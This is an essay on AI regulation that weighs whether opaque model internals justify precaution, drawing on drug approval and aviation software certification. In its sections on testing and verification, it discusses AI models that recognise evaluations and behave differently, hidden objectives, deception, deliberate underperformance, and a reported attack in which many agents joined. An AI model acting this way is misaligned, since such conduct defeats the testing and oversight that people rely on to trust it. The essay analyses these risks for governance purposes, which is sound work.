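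Frances Oldham Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW recounts. Merrell withdrew the application once it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey had no proof of those defects when she began to object, but by applying the rule "hold unless shown safe", she kept the drug from being approved before they were known.

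However, it worked only for sales. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial, and the FDA linked 17 American births to the drug. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, since customers with limited access or a company's own staff may already be using a model widely.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that companies now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked for its intended use, as well as evidence that it was safe. The evidence had to come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and participants had to consent. The FDA had 180 days to review an application, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't respond.

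The main new requirement, proof that a drug works, was not needed to stop thalidomide, which Kelsey had already held up on safety grounds. But it made safety decisions easier, because a regulator can hardly judge whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing how the drug helps patients. The amendments also show that a reversed burden of proof needs more than a rule making companies responsible for the proof. Congress specified that the evidence had to come from well-controlled studies, and what happened if the regulator did nothing. Developers of frontier models have no agreed equivalent of the well-controlled study.

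Congress did not require companies to explain how their drugs worked. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict measures to prevent its use in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010. The FDA could manage the risk without knowing the mechanism because it knew who was at risk and when.

Knowing thalidomide's mechanism earlier would still have been valuable. Rat embryos are fairly resistant to the drug, while rabbit embryos develop defects much like those in people. Without knowing how the drug acted, nobody could be sure in advance which animal was the better guide. AI testers face the same difficulty when they judge whether a model's behaviour in a simulated office is a good guide to its behaviour in a real one.

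### Why aircraft software has to be traceable

Aviation authorities generally accept the standard DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Engineers start with written requirements, break them down into more detailed ones and write code to meet them. An inspector must be able to trace a requirement to the code and the tests, and back again.

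Engineers must also measure how much of the code their tests run, which they call structural coverage. Suppose the software lets the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, open only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. For level A software, the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions met, one with only the wheels off the ground and one with only the throttle forward. If some code never runs during testing, the engineers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

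Authorities want this much detail because testing alone cannot give them the assurance they need. A catastrophic failure is supposed to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate that Littlewood and Strigini showed is far too low for any practical test to confirm. The standard therefore requires evidence of how the software was specified, written and checked, rather than a measured failure rate.

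Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this evidence either, and traceable code can correctly implement a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. By most accounts, the software did what its specification required. But investigators could find the cause, and Boeing could change the specific rule that produced the behaviour.

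A neural network does not fit this method. The program that runs it is short and repetitive, so a few inputs may exercise every line. Engineers could report full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network would respond to the next input, because its behaviour depends on the weights. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "find the runway" to particular weights. Werner (2025) concludes in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that requirements-driven certification is unsuitable for systems built this way.

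### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by changing the evidence it asks for. In a March 2024 concept paper, it proposed "learning assurance", a planned set of checks meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must perform at a specified level, cope with disturbances and work on data it has not seen before. EASA still calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but it asks developers to explain the system's inner workings only as far as is practicable. It accepts that they may not always succeed, in which case it expects other measures to deal with the remaining risk.

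In ordinary aviation software projects, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, a process they draw as a V. EASA adds a second V for a neural network's data and training, making a W. Developers must also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. For a system that finds runways in camera images, these might include daylight, a paved runway and a minimum visibility. Developers must then show that the training and test images cover these conditions.

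*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one way to check this by dividing the domain into small cells and seeing whether each contains enough data. If developers track three conditions, such as distance, height and the angle of the sun, and split each into ten intervals, they get 10³, or 1,000, cells, which they could fill with images. With ten conditions they get 10¹⁰, or ten billion, and the paper treats such complexity as a serious obstacle. Checking a frontier model this way would be much harder. A request of only 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most would be nonsense, but nobody has a short list of conditions that covers the rest.

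Small networks sometimes allow proof as well. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, and gives the example of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of these networks. The networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and produced advice on turning. Engineers could therefore state exactly what they wanted to prove, which nobody can yet do for a requirement such as "never helps anyone make a weapon".

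EASA also limits where airlines and manufacturers may use such networks. Under the 2024 paper, it would at first accept no machine learning component containing items at the two highest assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. For networks that learn without labelled examples, it would accept only the lowest of the four levels that concern safety. EASA would relax these limits as people gained experience. It thus responds to missing evidence by excluding these networks from the most safety-critical uses rather than from aviation altogether.

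EASA is still preparing the rules. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as part of fitting the EU AI Act into aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency published a draft third concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with nobody present. An industry standard is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft in early October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

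According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft concept paper, EASA considers artificial general intelligence outside "what can presently be certified" but includes large language models. The distinction makes sense if certification covers a specific function. EASA can examine how a language model suggests radio frequencies to a pilot, but an inspector would have very little to check if the system's function were to do whatever the user asks.

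### A frontier model beside a pill and an autopilot

Five features help explain why people can accept a drug whose mechanism is unexplained but ask for more from aircraft software. They also show where a frontier model differs from both.

| Feature | Medicine | Conventional aircraft software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | A stated condition, patient group and dose | A stated function on a type of aircraft | Almost any task a user can describe |
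| Failures across copies | Mostly separate for each patient | The same fault in every copy | The same weights in every copy, and agents that can coordinate |
| Resemblance of tests to use | Patients with the condition, though often healthier than later ones | Flight conditions that engineers can list | New uses, and users who search for failures |
| Recall | The company stops sales and collects stocks | The authority grounds the fleet | Possible for a hosted service, but not for downloaded weights |
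| Response to being tested | None from the drug, though patients may respond | None, unless somebody programs one | Some models recognise tests and behave differently |

Even the limits on a drug are not strict, since American doctors may prescribe it for conditions that the label does not mention. But the patient still needs a prescription, and a drug for mania cannot be used for tasks unrelated to medicine. An AI company could set similar limits by restricting a model to one task, with fixed inputs and a short list of permitted outputs, but it could not enforce them after publishing the weights.

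The worst case depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 1,000, independently of the others, and 1,000 people take it. On average one person dies, and the chance of more than ten deaths is about one in a hundred million. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model are in use, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail at once. The average is again one failure, but there is a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000 failures.

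Every dose of thalidomide also had the same flaw, and the drug injured thousands of people. But the injuries accumulated over years, so doctors could have prevented most of them by recognising the pattern sooner. Copies of a model can fail within minutes of each other, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack in July.

Aircraft makers reduce shared failures by using different designs for the same job. The Airbus A320, for example, has two kinds of flight control computer with separately written software. Separately written programs can still fail together, which limits the benefit. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. An AI company could similarly use one model to check another's work, but models trained on much of the same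 text may well make the same mistakes.

Testing also works better for drugs and aircraft because the natural hazards they face mostly do not adapt to get around safeguards. Some users of AI models, however, look for wording that gets past safety training, and they can share it with others. The closest parallel in medicine is bacteria, which evolve resistance to drugs.

Recall is the easiest feature to supply, provided the company keeps the model's weights private. The FDA organised a nationwide effort to recover thalidomide, and any pills it missed would eventually have run out or spoiled, but a downloaded model can be used indefinitely.

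### When the product can tell that it is being tested

Patients in drug trials often feel better because they believe they are taking a drug, so researchers give some of them a placebo and tell neither the patients nor their doctors who received which. An AI model, unlike a drug, may itself respond to being tested. Testers can use part of the same remedy by disguising tests as ordinary work, for example by reusing real customers' requests. This is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, because testers have few real cases to copy and cannot let the model cause real damage.

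In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Because somebody had written this routine, an inspector with the code and the requirements had a chance of finding it. The traceability that aviation demands is well suited to exposing such a routine, since no legitimate requirement would justify it. An AI model may learn in training to behave differently during tests without anybody having programmed it to, so an inspector would have no line of code to find.

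Testing on the road worked because the cars could not detect that researchers were measuring them. The equivalent for a model is to monitor it in ordinary use, which can reveal a problem only after release. That may be enough for small harms that a company can stop, but it is a poor way to discover whether a model would help someone start an epidemic.

### Giving a model some of a medicine's advantages

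A hospital that uses a hosted model to sort incoming letters among 12 departments can judge whether it sorts well enough without knowing how it works internally. The hospital can test the model on last year's letters, compare its choices with those of experienced staff, and switch it off if patients start ending up in the wrong clinic. The model could still detect that it is being tested, but it can only choose one of 12 departments, so it can do little worse than misdirect a letter.

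Checking the output can also replace some knowledge of the mechanism. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if people fully and independently verify what it produces. If they rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Software engineers could apply the same rule to a model that writes mathematical proofs, because a separate program can check each step. Checking the output offers much less protection when a model acts on a computer network faster than anyone can review its actions.

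The same model would be a very different product as a general assistant with access to email, software tools and laboratory equipment. The company could still withdraw a hosted version and could restrict some of the tools. But every useful tool it adds makes the tests less representative and gives a model that recognises when it is being tested more ways to do harm.

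## Should unverifiable internals trigger precaution by themselves?

A system that sorts a hospital's letters and a general assistant could run on the same weights, and nobody can explain how those weights produce an answer in either use. Most people would still want more caution over the assistant. Since the explanation is missing in both cases, its absence alone cannot justify treating them differently.

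People who think that a model's unexplained workings should affect its release may be making any of three claims:

- Opacity alone is enough. If nobody can verify a model's internal mechanisms, the developer must take precautions before release, whatever the model can do.
- Opacity is enough together with a threat. The developer must take precautions only if the model also poses a plausible threat of serious harm.
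- Opacity limits what a developer may claim. The developer may release the model but may not assert, for example, that it has no hidden objective.

"Opacity" here means only the lack of internal verification, not secrecy. A hidden objective is an aim that a model learned in training and does not reveal in its ordinary answers. If tests cannot exclude a hidden objective, that is a good reason to stop a developer from saying that there is none, but keeping the model off the market requires a further argument.

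### An argument in five premises

The further argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Some releases carry a plausible threat of serious or irreversible harm.
2. Behavioural testing cannot show that the probability of this harm is acceptably low.
3. Only internal verification could show it.
4. Internal verification is not available.
5. Where nobody can put an acceptable limit on such a threat, the developer must show safety or accept restrictions.

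If all five premises are true, the developer cannot show that the model is safe and has to accept restrictions. The argument supports the opacity-plus-threat rule but not the opacity-alone rule, because a model that poses no plausible threat does not satisfy the first premise. It does not specify how heavy the restrictions should be.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make a similar argument about agents that plan over long periods. They think such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build agents that capable. This goes further than the five premises, which would let a developer build such an agent under strong enough restrictions.

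### Releases that carry a serious threat

The evidence on biological misuse and cyber attacks supports the first premise for the most capable models, and the evidence on loss of control supports it more weakly. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory tests in these three areas and in automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he called his company's model Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat to national security.

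Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing or seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. Either suspicion is a reason to discount what Amodei says about his own product. But the premise doesn't depend on his word, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company and the UK AI Security Institute has run its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The premise applies to each release of a model, so a regulator would have to judge a filtered public service separately from the same model's downloadable weights.

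### What behavioural testing can settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, divide safety claims by the evidence they need. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within stated limits, but they do not accept such tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

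Regulators can judge most risks of misuse by what a model can do. If a model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, a regulator can assume that somebody will ask it to and check whether the filters would stop them, without knowing how the model does it. Better knowledge of the mechanisms would still help. Amodei thinks that researchers who could see inside a model might find out what dangerous knowledge it has and block whole classes of tricks for extracting it. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since customers may later get more out of the model than the testers did.

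Hidden objectives are harder to judge from behaviour, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formally explains why. If two descriptions of how a model would behave in every possible situation predict exactly the same test results, an evaluator cannot use those results to determine which description is true. When a model can detect some cue that it is being tests and is flexible enough to act on that cue, some descriptions will agree on every test but differ outside the tests.

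To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation, but it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. He used ordinary training methods and no harmful material. The experiment does not show that commercial models develop this behaviour by accident, but evidence that some frontier models recognise tests makes it a reasonable worry.

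A calculation with invented figures shows how far testing can go. Before any tests, a regulator thinks that a model has an 89% chance of being sound, a 10% chance of being bad in a way that the tests would reveal nine times out of ten, and a 1% chance of misbehaving only when it detects no test. The model then passes. The weights for the three possibilities are now

0.89, 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 0.01,

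which add up to 0.91. Dividing each by 0.91 gives about 97.8%, 1.1% and 1.1%. The tests have cut the chance of a bad model from 11% to 2.2%, which makes them well worth running. But the chance that the model is one that recognises tests has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, and more tests of the same kind will never lower it.

A regulator who could accept a 3% chance of a bad model could stop there. If she needed a chance below 0.1%, she would need other evidence or a good reason to start from a figure much lower than 1%. Disguised tests might provide some of that evidence, because the formal result applies only if the model has a cue that it is being tested. The second premise is therefore true for hidden objectives in models that recognise tests and for behaviours too rare to appear in any practical number of trials, but it is often false for misuse.

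### Keeping harm down without understanding the model

The third premise, that only internal verification could show the probability of harm to be low enough, is the weakest. People can limit what a dangerous dog does without understanding its mind if they have a good fence. For an AI model, the probability that one opportunity for harm leads to harm is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail | attempt).

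Internal verification would help estimate the chance that the model tries something harmful. An engineer who knows nothing about that chance can assume the worst and set it to 1. The probability of harm is then no higher than the chance that the safeguards fail, which she may be able to measure without examining the model's internals.

OpenAI now works partly in this way. It accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (its models' tendency to do what people intend) to prevent harm. During research, it therefore runs models in restricted environments on computers without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

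The limit on harm gets weaker as attempts multiply. Suppose that the safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts, that 1,000 copies of a model each make one attempt, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The failure rate is also hard to measure if the models used to test the safeguards perform below their ability. An agent on a customer's network needs access to be useful, so the developer cannot isolate it as it would in a laboratory. OpenAI gives more weight to alignment and system controls as its models gain broader access. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer restrict its access.

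*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, asks whether anyone would still need to understand those mechanisms if they could guarantee safety another way. It finds no agreement on whether better methods will make such understanding less necessary. For now, it recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

Seth and Sankarapu answer the case for external safeguards by distinguishing two kinds of assurance. Safeguards limit the risk as long as they hold, while evidence about mechanisms limits it as long as the model has the property in question. This is a good reason to want both, but it implies that safeguards can sometimes be enough. The third premise would be more accurate if it read "only internal verification, or safeguards that hold whatever the model tries, could show it". In that form it still applies to a capable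 agent with broad access and to published weights, but no longer to the letter sorter.

### Partial knowledge of a model's mechanisms

The fourth premise holds if "internal verification" means establishing that a frontier model has no hidden objective. But results such as the Jacobian lens show that researchers can establish some things by examining a model's internals, so the premise is too strong if it means they can establish nothing that way.

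In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American start-up Goodfire, argued that networks look more opaque than they are because people have used bad tools. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, describes his work on GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons, the units of the network. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using newer AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

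Neel Nanda replied that a neuron's meaning may not reveal what the network does with it. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could have a sinister role when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so a complete list of what each neuron means on its own would leave much unexamined, even in this old and small model.

Probes can also do well on a narrow question. Seth and Sankarapu report an experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A developer could use such a probe to choose which responses to review, but not to show that a model never deceives,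 since up to five deceptive responses would get through.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about interpretability in general, which may detect deception but "does not certify a lack thereof". Even Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from aiming mainly at a full understanding of models to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers need internal methods now, even incomplete ones. The shift is sensible, but it makes full verification less likely in the near future.

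### Who should bear the remaining doubt

The fifth premise is a judgement about who should lose when nobody can settle the matter. Under this premise, as in *Telstra*, the burden of proof shifts to the developer only after somebody has shown a plausible threat. A developer that cannot show safety may then choose restrictions.

Amodei's position comes close to this premise but stops short of a rule that opacity alone should trigger precaution. In a 2025 essay, he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI works. But he opposed requiring companies to inspect their models' mechanisms, at least for the time being, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose how they used interpretability. By June 2026, he wanted frontier models to undergo technical tests and audits modelled on aviation, with governments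 able to block or reverse a release that fell short. In Axios' account of the proposal, the tests are tied to named dangers, not to whether anyone can explain the model.

The investor David Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expects it to cause queues for approval and a disadvantage in competing with China. His objection is stronger against a rule that makes every model wait a long time than against one that applies only to models that pose a threat.

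A developer could begin to show that a model is safe by identifying and defending the assumptions behind its tests, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues developers should. It might assume, for example, that the model did not deliberately underperform and that customers will not connect the model to more powerful tools. A regulator could then fit the restrictions to the assumptions that remain in doubt. If the developer cannot rule out deliberate underperformance, the regulator might require it to log everything the model does and keep the model away from power stations.

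Such restrictions can also come after release if the developer still hosts the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts.

### Opaque translators and opaque people

A rule that required precaution whenever a model's internals could not be verified would apply to every large neural network, including those that translate menus, sort photographs and turn speech into text. It would treat a translation tool the same as an agent that can break into computers. Heavy precautions would take many harmless products off the market, while light ones would do little about the agent.

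A supporter of the rule could reply that precautions may be very light. Doctors can read on lithium's label that its mechanism is unknown, and a translation tool could carry a similar notice. This keeps the rule from being absurd, but lawmakers would then need a separate test to decide which models require more than a notice, and nearly all the practical effect would come from that test.

Under some laws, opacity is already enough to rule out a model for a particular use. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders may be unable to use an opaque model because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Such laws usually exist so that an applicant who is refused a loan can learn why and challenge the decision. The lender owes her an explanation even if the model's decisions are excellent. This reasoning does not extend to a catastrophe, where people want to prevent the harm and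 would gain little from having it explained.

Several proposals use triggers that do distinguish the translator from the agent. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that general precautionary rules are a poor fit for language models and favors rules for specific applications. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would require pre-release tests that depend on a standard scale of agency. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, and warns that training compute may be a misleading measure for agents that reason and plan while in use.

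Rules for each application work well for a loan model or a medical scanner, but a general agent may have thousands of applications that its developer never listed. Rules based on the degree of autonomy suit such an agent better. They would miss a chatbot that takes no actions but gives excellent instructions for making a virus, so lawmakers would also have to consider dangerous knowledge.

Another objection to the opacity-alone rule is that human minds are opaque too. Hospitals judge a surgeon by her training and record, and supervise her early work, without verifying her brain. Amodei lists human brain development among things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

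The usual reply is that people are slower, separate and accountable. A dishonest clerk can falsify only so many files in a day. His colleagues have different dispositions, so they may notice and report him, whereas copies of a model share the same weights. He can also lose his job or go to prison. A court can punish the company behind a model, but nobody knows how to deter the model itself in a similar way. People also have thousands of years of experience with other people and share their basic makeup, so they have better grounds for predicting how a stranger will behave outside an interview than how a model will.

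The reply is convincing, but it does not show that opacity alone should trigger precaution. It lists differences in speed, copying and accountability, and none of these makes a translator that only returns text dangerous. Organisations cannot read people's minds either, and they add controls where the possible damage is large. For example, banks require two signatures for large payments, and armed forces require two officers to launch a nuclear missile. These controls depend on the threat and do not require a theory of how the brain works.

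### Dangers missing from the list

The opacity-plus-threat rule needs somebody to name a threat, and some critics think developers already rely too much on threats they can name. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks from between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote in their own names for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where people must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones they cannot detect. They found that most of the frameworks dealt with detectable threats, some said a little about improving detection, and hardly any dealt with undetected threats.

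Meta's framework considered only catastrophes that the company could trace a path to and simulate. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that ability well enough. OpenAI promised to identify unknown categories of catastrophe "as they emerge", which may be too late. None of the frameworks described a way to estimate the total probability of catastrophe, including from unforeseen causes.

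Collman and colleagues would accept a rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by unexpected routes, because a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions. They believe the true figures would show that continued development is reckless, and they think companies have a strong motive not to calculate them. Ziosi and colleagues support part of this criticism, finding that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

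Some of the frameworks have since changed. European rules, for example, now require companies that signed the Code of Practice to consider harmful manipulation and to leave a margin for mistaken assessments. But these changes still don't produce an estimate for dangers that nobody has listed.

The strongest reply to the MIRI paper is that nobody knows how to produce such an estimate. One expert may say 20% and another 0.2%, and neither could show the other to be wrong. Every new technology also has unknown dangers, so their existence gives a regulator little help in deciding which model to hold back. The regulator can instead require precautions that work against many dangers at once, even unidentified ones, such as limited access at first, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model.

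The answer is a good one but leaves two gaps. Developers could estimate part of the risk from their own records. Suppose that a company has released ten models and that two of them later showed a dangerous ability missing from its list. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a series of similar products, the chance of such a surprise in the next model is

(2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 25%.

This would make it hard for the company to claim that its list was complete, although it is not the chance of a catastrophe and the next model may differ from the earlier ones. The other gap is that monitoring and withdrawal may come too late if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

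MIRI's argument is therefore strong against any developer who claims to have covered every substantial threat. It is weaker as a test for particular releases, because unlisted dangers could in principle apply to the translator too. MIRI could reply that surprises are more likely and more serious in very capable models, which seems right. But a rule based on that reply would use capability as its trigger, which would make it a form of the opacity-plus-threat rule with a low evidence threshold.

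### What developers would gain under each rule

A rule about opacity also affects how much developers spend on reducing it. Developers have had little commercial reason to reduce opacity. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic's interpretability work had no commercial value for about its first four years.

A rule that blocks a model's release solely because its internals cannot be verified appears to offer the largest reward for verification, since the first company to verify a model could sell it while its rivals waited. But the reward may not motivate companies if they expect verification to take many years. They might find it cheaper to lobby for a loose definition of "verified" and then buy an audit that satisfies it.

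Under the opacity-plus-threat rule, a developer could earn lighter restrictions with partial evidence, so smaller advances would be worth making. The developer could also try to avoid the rule by not searching thoroughly for threats. A rule-out standard would reduce that incentive.

The limited-claims rule burdens developers least and gives them the weakest incentive, because a company that may not say "this model has no hidden objective" can leave the claim out of its marketing. The rule would matter more if customers or insurers asked for the claim and paid more when they got it. Otherwise, interpretability research may need public funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for faster progress on national security grounds.

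Rewarding developers for passing an audit of a model's internals gives them an incentive to pass it even if the model is unsafe. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to have internal activity that looks right to a probe but plays no part in its behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that developers who remove detectable deception may end up selecting models that are better at hiding it. A developer that repeatedly trains a model against its auditor's probe could make the model look better while making the probe useless.

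Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers support each claim about a model with three kinds of evidence, which together would be harder to fake than one. For the claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, the developer would supply a probe that recognises such requests from the model's activity, an experiment showing that disabling certain components reduces refusals, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. A superficial audit would be unlikely to require any of these. An outside verifier would repeat the work on a secured computer and publish the result even if the work failed to replicate. But the proposal is for a voluntary pilot, and they think only part of it is practical today, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. If the pilot failed, they would have governments ask developers to prove narrower claims.

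*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds that current policies rarely specify how anyone would use knowledge of a model's mechanisms. Until policies do, developers cannot know which research a regulator would reward.

### Three invented models

The rules are easier to compare when applied to three models, none of which anyone can fully explain. The first is a small translator that runs on a phone, returns only text, and fails every test of dangerous biological and cyber knowledge. The second is a frontier agent that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks and works for hours without supervision. It has passed its behavioural tests, although it recognised that some of them were tests. The third is the same agent after outside auditors have examined part of its internal activity and found no hidden objective.

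| Model | Opacity alone | Opacity plus threat | Limited claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small translator | Precautions required | No special precautions | Release allowed, without a claim that it has no hidden objective |
| Frontier agent | Precautions required | Show safety or accept restrictions | Release allowed, without that claim |
| Audited frontier agent | Precautions required, unless a partial audit counts as verification | Show safety or accept restrictions, with the audit as evidence | Release allowed, with an accurate description of the audit |

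Only the opacity-alone rule imposes precautions on the translator. That is a poor result, because the translator's tests and limited outputs already make serious harm unlikely.

The unaudited agent shows the weakness of the limited-claims rule. A developer could state on the first page of its report that it does not know whether the agent has a hidden objective, and then release the agent to everyone. The warning might deter careful customers, but it would not protect a hospital from an attack on its network by someone else's agent. The opacity-plus-threat rule would require the developer to do more than disclose its uncertainty, perhaps by starting with a few monitored customers and keeping the weights private.

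The verdict on the audited agent depends on how good the audit is. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 4% chance of a hidden objective before the audit, and that such an objective would lead to a catastrophe 5% of the time. The risk was then 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit used earlier. If the audit would find a hidden objective 60% of the time and never raises false alarms, then by the earlier calculation, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective to about 1.6% and the risk of catastrophe to about 0.08%, just below the limit. If the audit would find one only 20% of the time, the risk is still about 0.16%. The auditors would report finding nothing in both cases, so a regulator needs to know how often their methods find problems that are really there.

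The audit also doesn't cover misuse. A customer who wants to break into a hospital would get the same help from the audited agent as from the other one, so the developer would need the same filters for both. If the developer published the audited agent's weights, other people could retrain the agent, and the audit would no longer apply to the model they were using.

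## Proportionate measures and the cost of delay

When a developer cannot show that a capable agent is safe, someone has to decide how to restrict it, and every restriction has drawbacks. If a company holds back a model that could help find new drugs, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The public may also face the same danger anyway if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later. Some critics think such cases show a basic flaw in the precautionary principle.

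### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". He takes the strong form to require regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. In most disputed cases, people face such risks whether they act or not, so the strong form forbids both acting and not acting.

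His most familiar example is the "drug lag". Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. Restrictions can also create substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which adds to global warming.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they neglect how likely a bad outcome is. These habits could also distort decisions about AI, because many people will remember that 700 agents attacked a company, but nobody can identify any patient who died because a model was released three months late.

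He aims this objection only at the strong form, since he finds the weak form sensible, if obvious. Even his version of the strong form requires a threat to be scientifically plausible. The objection therefore applies only when harms on both sides are plausible, which may well be true of the most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His company sells AI, and the forecast may be far too hopeful, but even a small fraction of that progress would save many thousands of lives.

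### Choosing the least bad worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle based on a rule called maximin. A person using this rule looks at the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to everything, the rule would be absurd, because nobody would ever cross a road to have lunch with a friend. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited it to cases that meet three conditions:

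- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic.

Gardiner's rule answers Sunstein because it compares worst cases instead of forbidding them all. But it does not clearly support keeping a useful model from everyone. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds that the model will help start an epidemic, and an epidemic would be unacceptable, but patients waiting for a treatment care a great deal about the possible gains. The rule fits better if medical researchers already have monitored access and the only question is whether to release the model to the public.

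If a careless rival will release a similar model, an epidemic may follow whether or not a company releases its own. The worst cases of releasing and withholding are then about equally bad, so maximin cannot decide between them. A government that can restrict both companies has a better reason to use the rule.

### Testing the precaution by its own rule

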